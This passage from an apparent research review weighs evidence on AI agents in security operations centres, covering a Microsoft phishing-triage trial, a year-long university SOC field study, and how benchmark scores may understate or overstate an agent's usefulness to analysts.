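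In the main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent closes every email it considers harmless, so analysts see only the rest, and that it makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails from which Microsoft drew the sample. When the agent's precision and recall were 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, F1 was 0.77. Recall for analysts with the agent was then 0.70, compared with 0.79 for analysts working alone, though that difference could be chance.

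The payment scheme may also have made the unaided analysts look worse. A malicious email that they recognised as such was worth four points, and a harmless one only one. To maximize their expected points, they would have had to call an email malicious whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. That may help explain why only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious.

Analysts with the agent took 50.5 minutes to work through all 25 emails, against 56.9 for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they match its other times only if read as minutes for the whole queue.) Most of the 6.5-fold gain therefore comes from letting the agent close emails without an analyst reviewing them.

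Bono also planted wrong verdicts to find out whether analysts would notice them. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent:

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious", but a wrong verdict of "harmless" made them almost three times as likely to miss an attack. Bono takes this as support for automatically closing emails the agent judges harmless, since people add little by checking them. It could equally be a reason to hide the agent's verdict from the analysts checking them.

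The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts in simulated investigations were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate with Dropzone AI's product. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the 148-participant study independent, but also says it released the research in partnership with the Alliance.

### A year inside a university's SOC

Field studies show what analysts do with an agent on their own alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations center, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Two researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report. It ran on local machines, mostly with a small open-weight model. Six other analysts chose to use it on a total of 108 tickets, and three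 of them handled 100 of those.

The three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. Before the trial, the first had estimated that a ticket took 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and the second about 15. The third had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, so the 20.6-minute median does not clearly show a saving. The team estimates an overall saving of 30% to 50%, based partly on what the analysts said afterwards. The trial had no control group, and analysts may have picked tickets that suited the agent.

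Analysts used at least some of the draft's text in 91% of their final reports, but kept the agent's verdict in only 67%. One frequent alert concerned connections through Cloudflare, a service that students can use to reach their own devices from outside. The agent marked 15 of these alerts as uncertain. The analysts closed them as harmless because they knew how common such connections were on campus, which the agent could not have learned from its tools.

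### Do the scores understate or overstate the benefit?

The university study supports the view that benchmarks understate usefulness. A benchmark that used the analysts' verdicts as its answer key would have marked the agent wrong on a third of the tickets, but most of its work on those tickets was still useful. Analysts also tend to ask for help with their own reasoning. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a study by Australia's science agency CSIRO and the security company eSentire, analysed 3,090 requests from 45 analysts over ten months. Only 4% of the requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*. A test that scores only the verdict would not measure most of the help these analysts wanted.

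How an agent presents its findings also affects whether analysts use it. Banstola and colleagues' agent at first reported its lookups as text, and analysts hardly used it. The team then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so that analysts could check a claim at a glance. By the last four weeks, the agent was handling 48% of the SOC's tickets. Some of the growth may have come from analysts getting used to the agent, but a benchmark of the underlying model would not have measured any effect of the screenshots.

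This argument depends on people catching the agent's mistakes. In the university study, analysts often overruled alarming verdicts, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 verdicts of "harmless". These may all have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, and verdicts of this kind misled analysts in Microsoft's trial. Output can also look useful without helping analysts. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed tool for explaining AI decisions that analysts rarely used and that did not make them more accurate.

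There are also good reasons to think benchmarks overstate the benefit. Of the 87 core studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, only nine used real SOC data or a working deployment, and only one tested a system in more than one environment. A model may learn that a certain machine is always harmless because it is the company's own vulnerability scanner, then apply that lesson in another environment where it is false. Benchmarks built on alerts also leave out attacks that raise none. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks.

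Attackers in recorded data don't respond to the defence, and Ndichu and colleagues found few tests against attackers who adapt. This matters most where an agent closes cases on its own, because an attacker who learns which emails the agent classifies as harmless can write similar ones that no analyst will see. The agent's perfect record on 93 old emails is weak evidence of how it would perform against such an attacker.

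The two views are compatible because they concern different uses of agents. Benchmark scores probably understate how useful an agent is when it collects evidence for a person to check, and probably make an agent that dismisses alerts alone look safer than it is.

None of these trials directly tests whether a higher benchmark score means more help to analysts, because each evaluates a single product. Researchers would have to give analysts several models with different scores and compare the results. Banstola and colleagues' software let analysts switch models, but they did so on only one of the 108 tickets.
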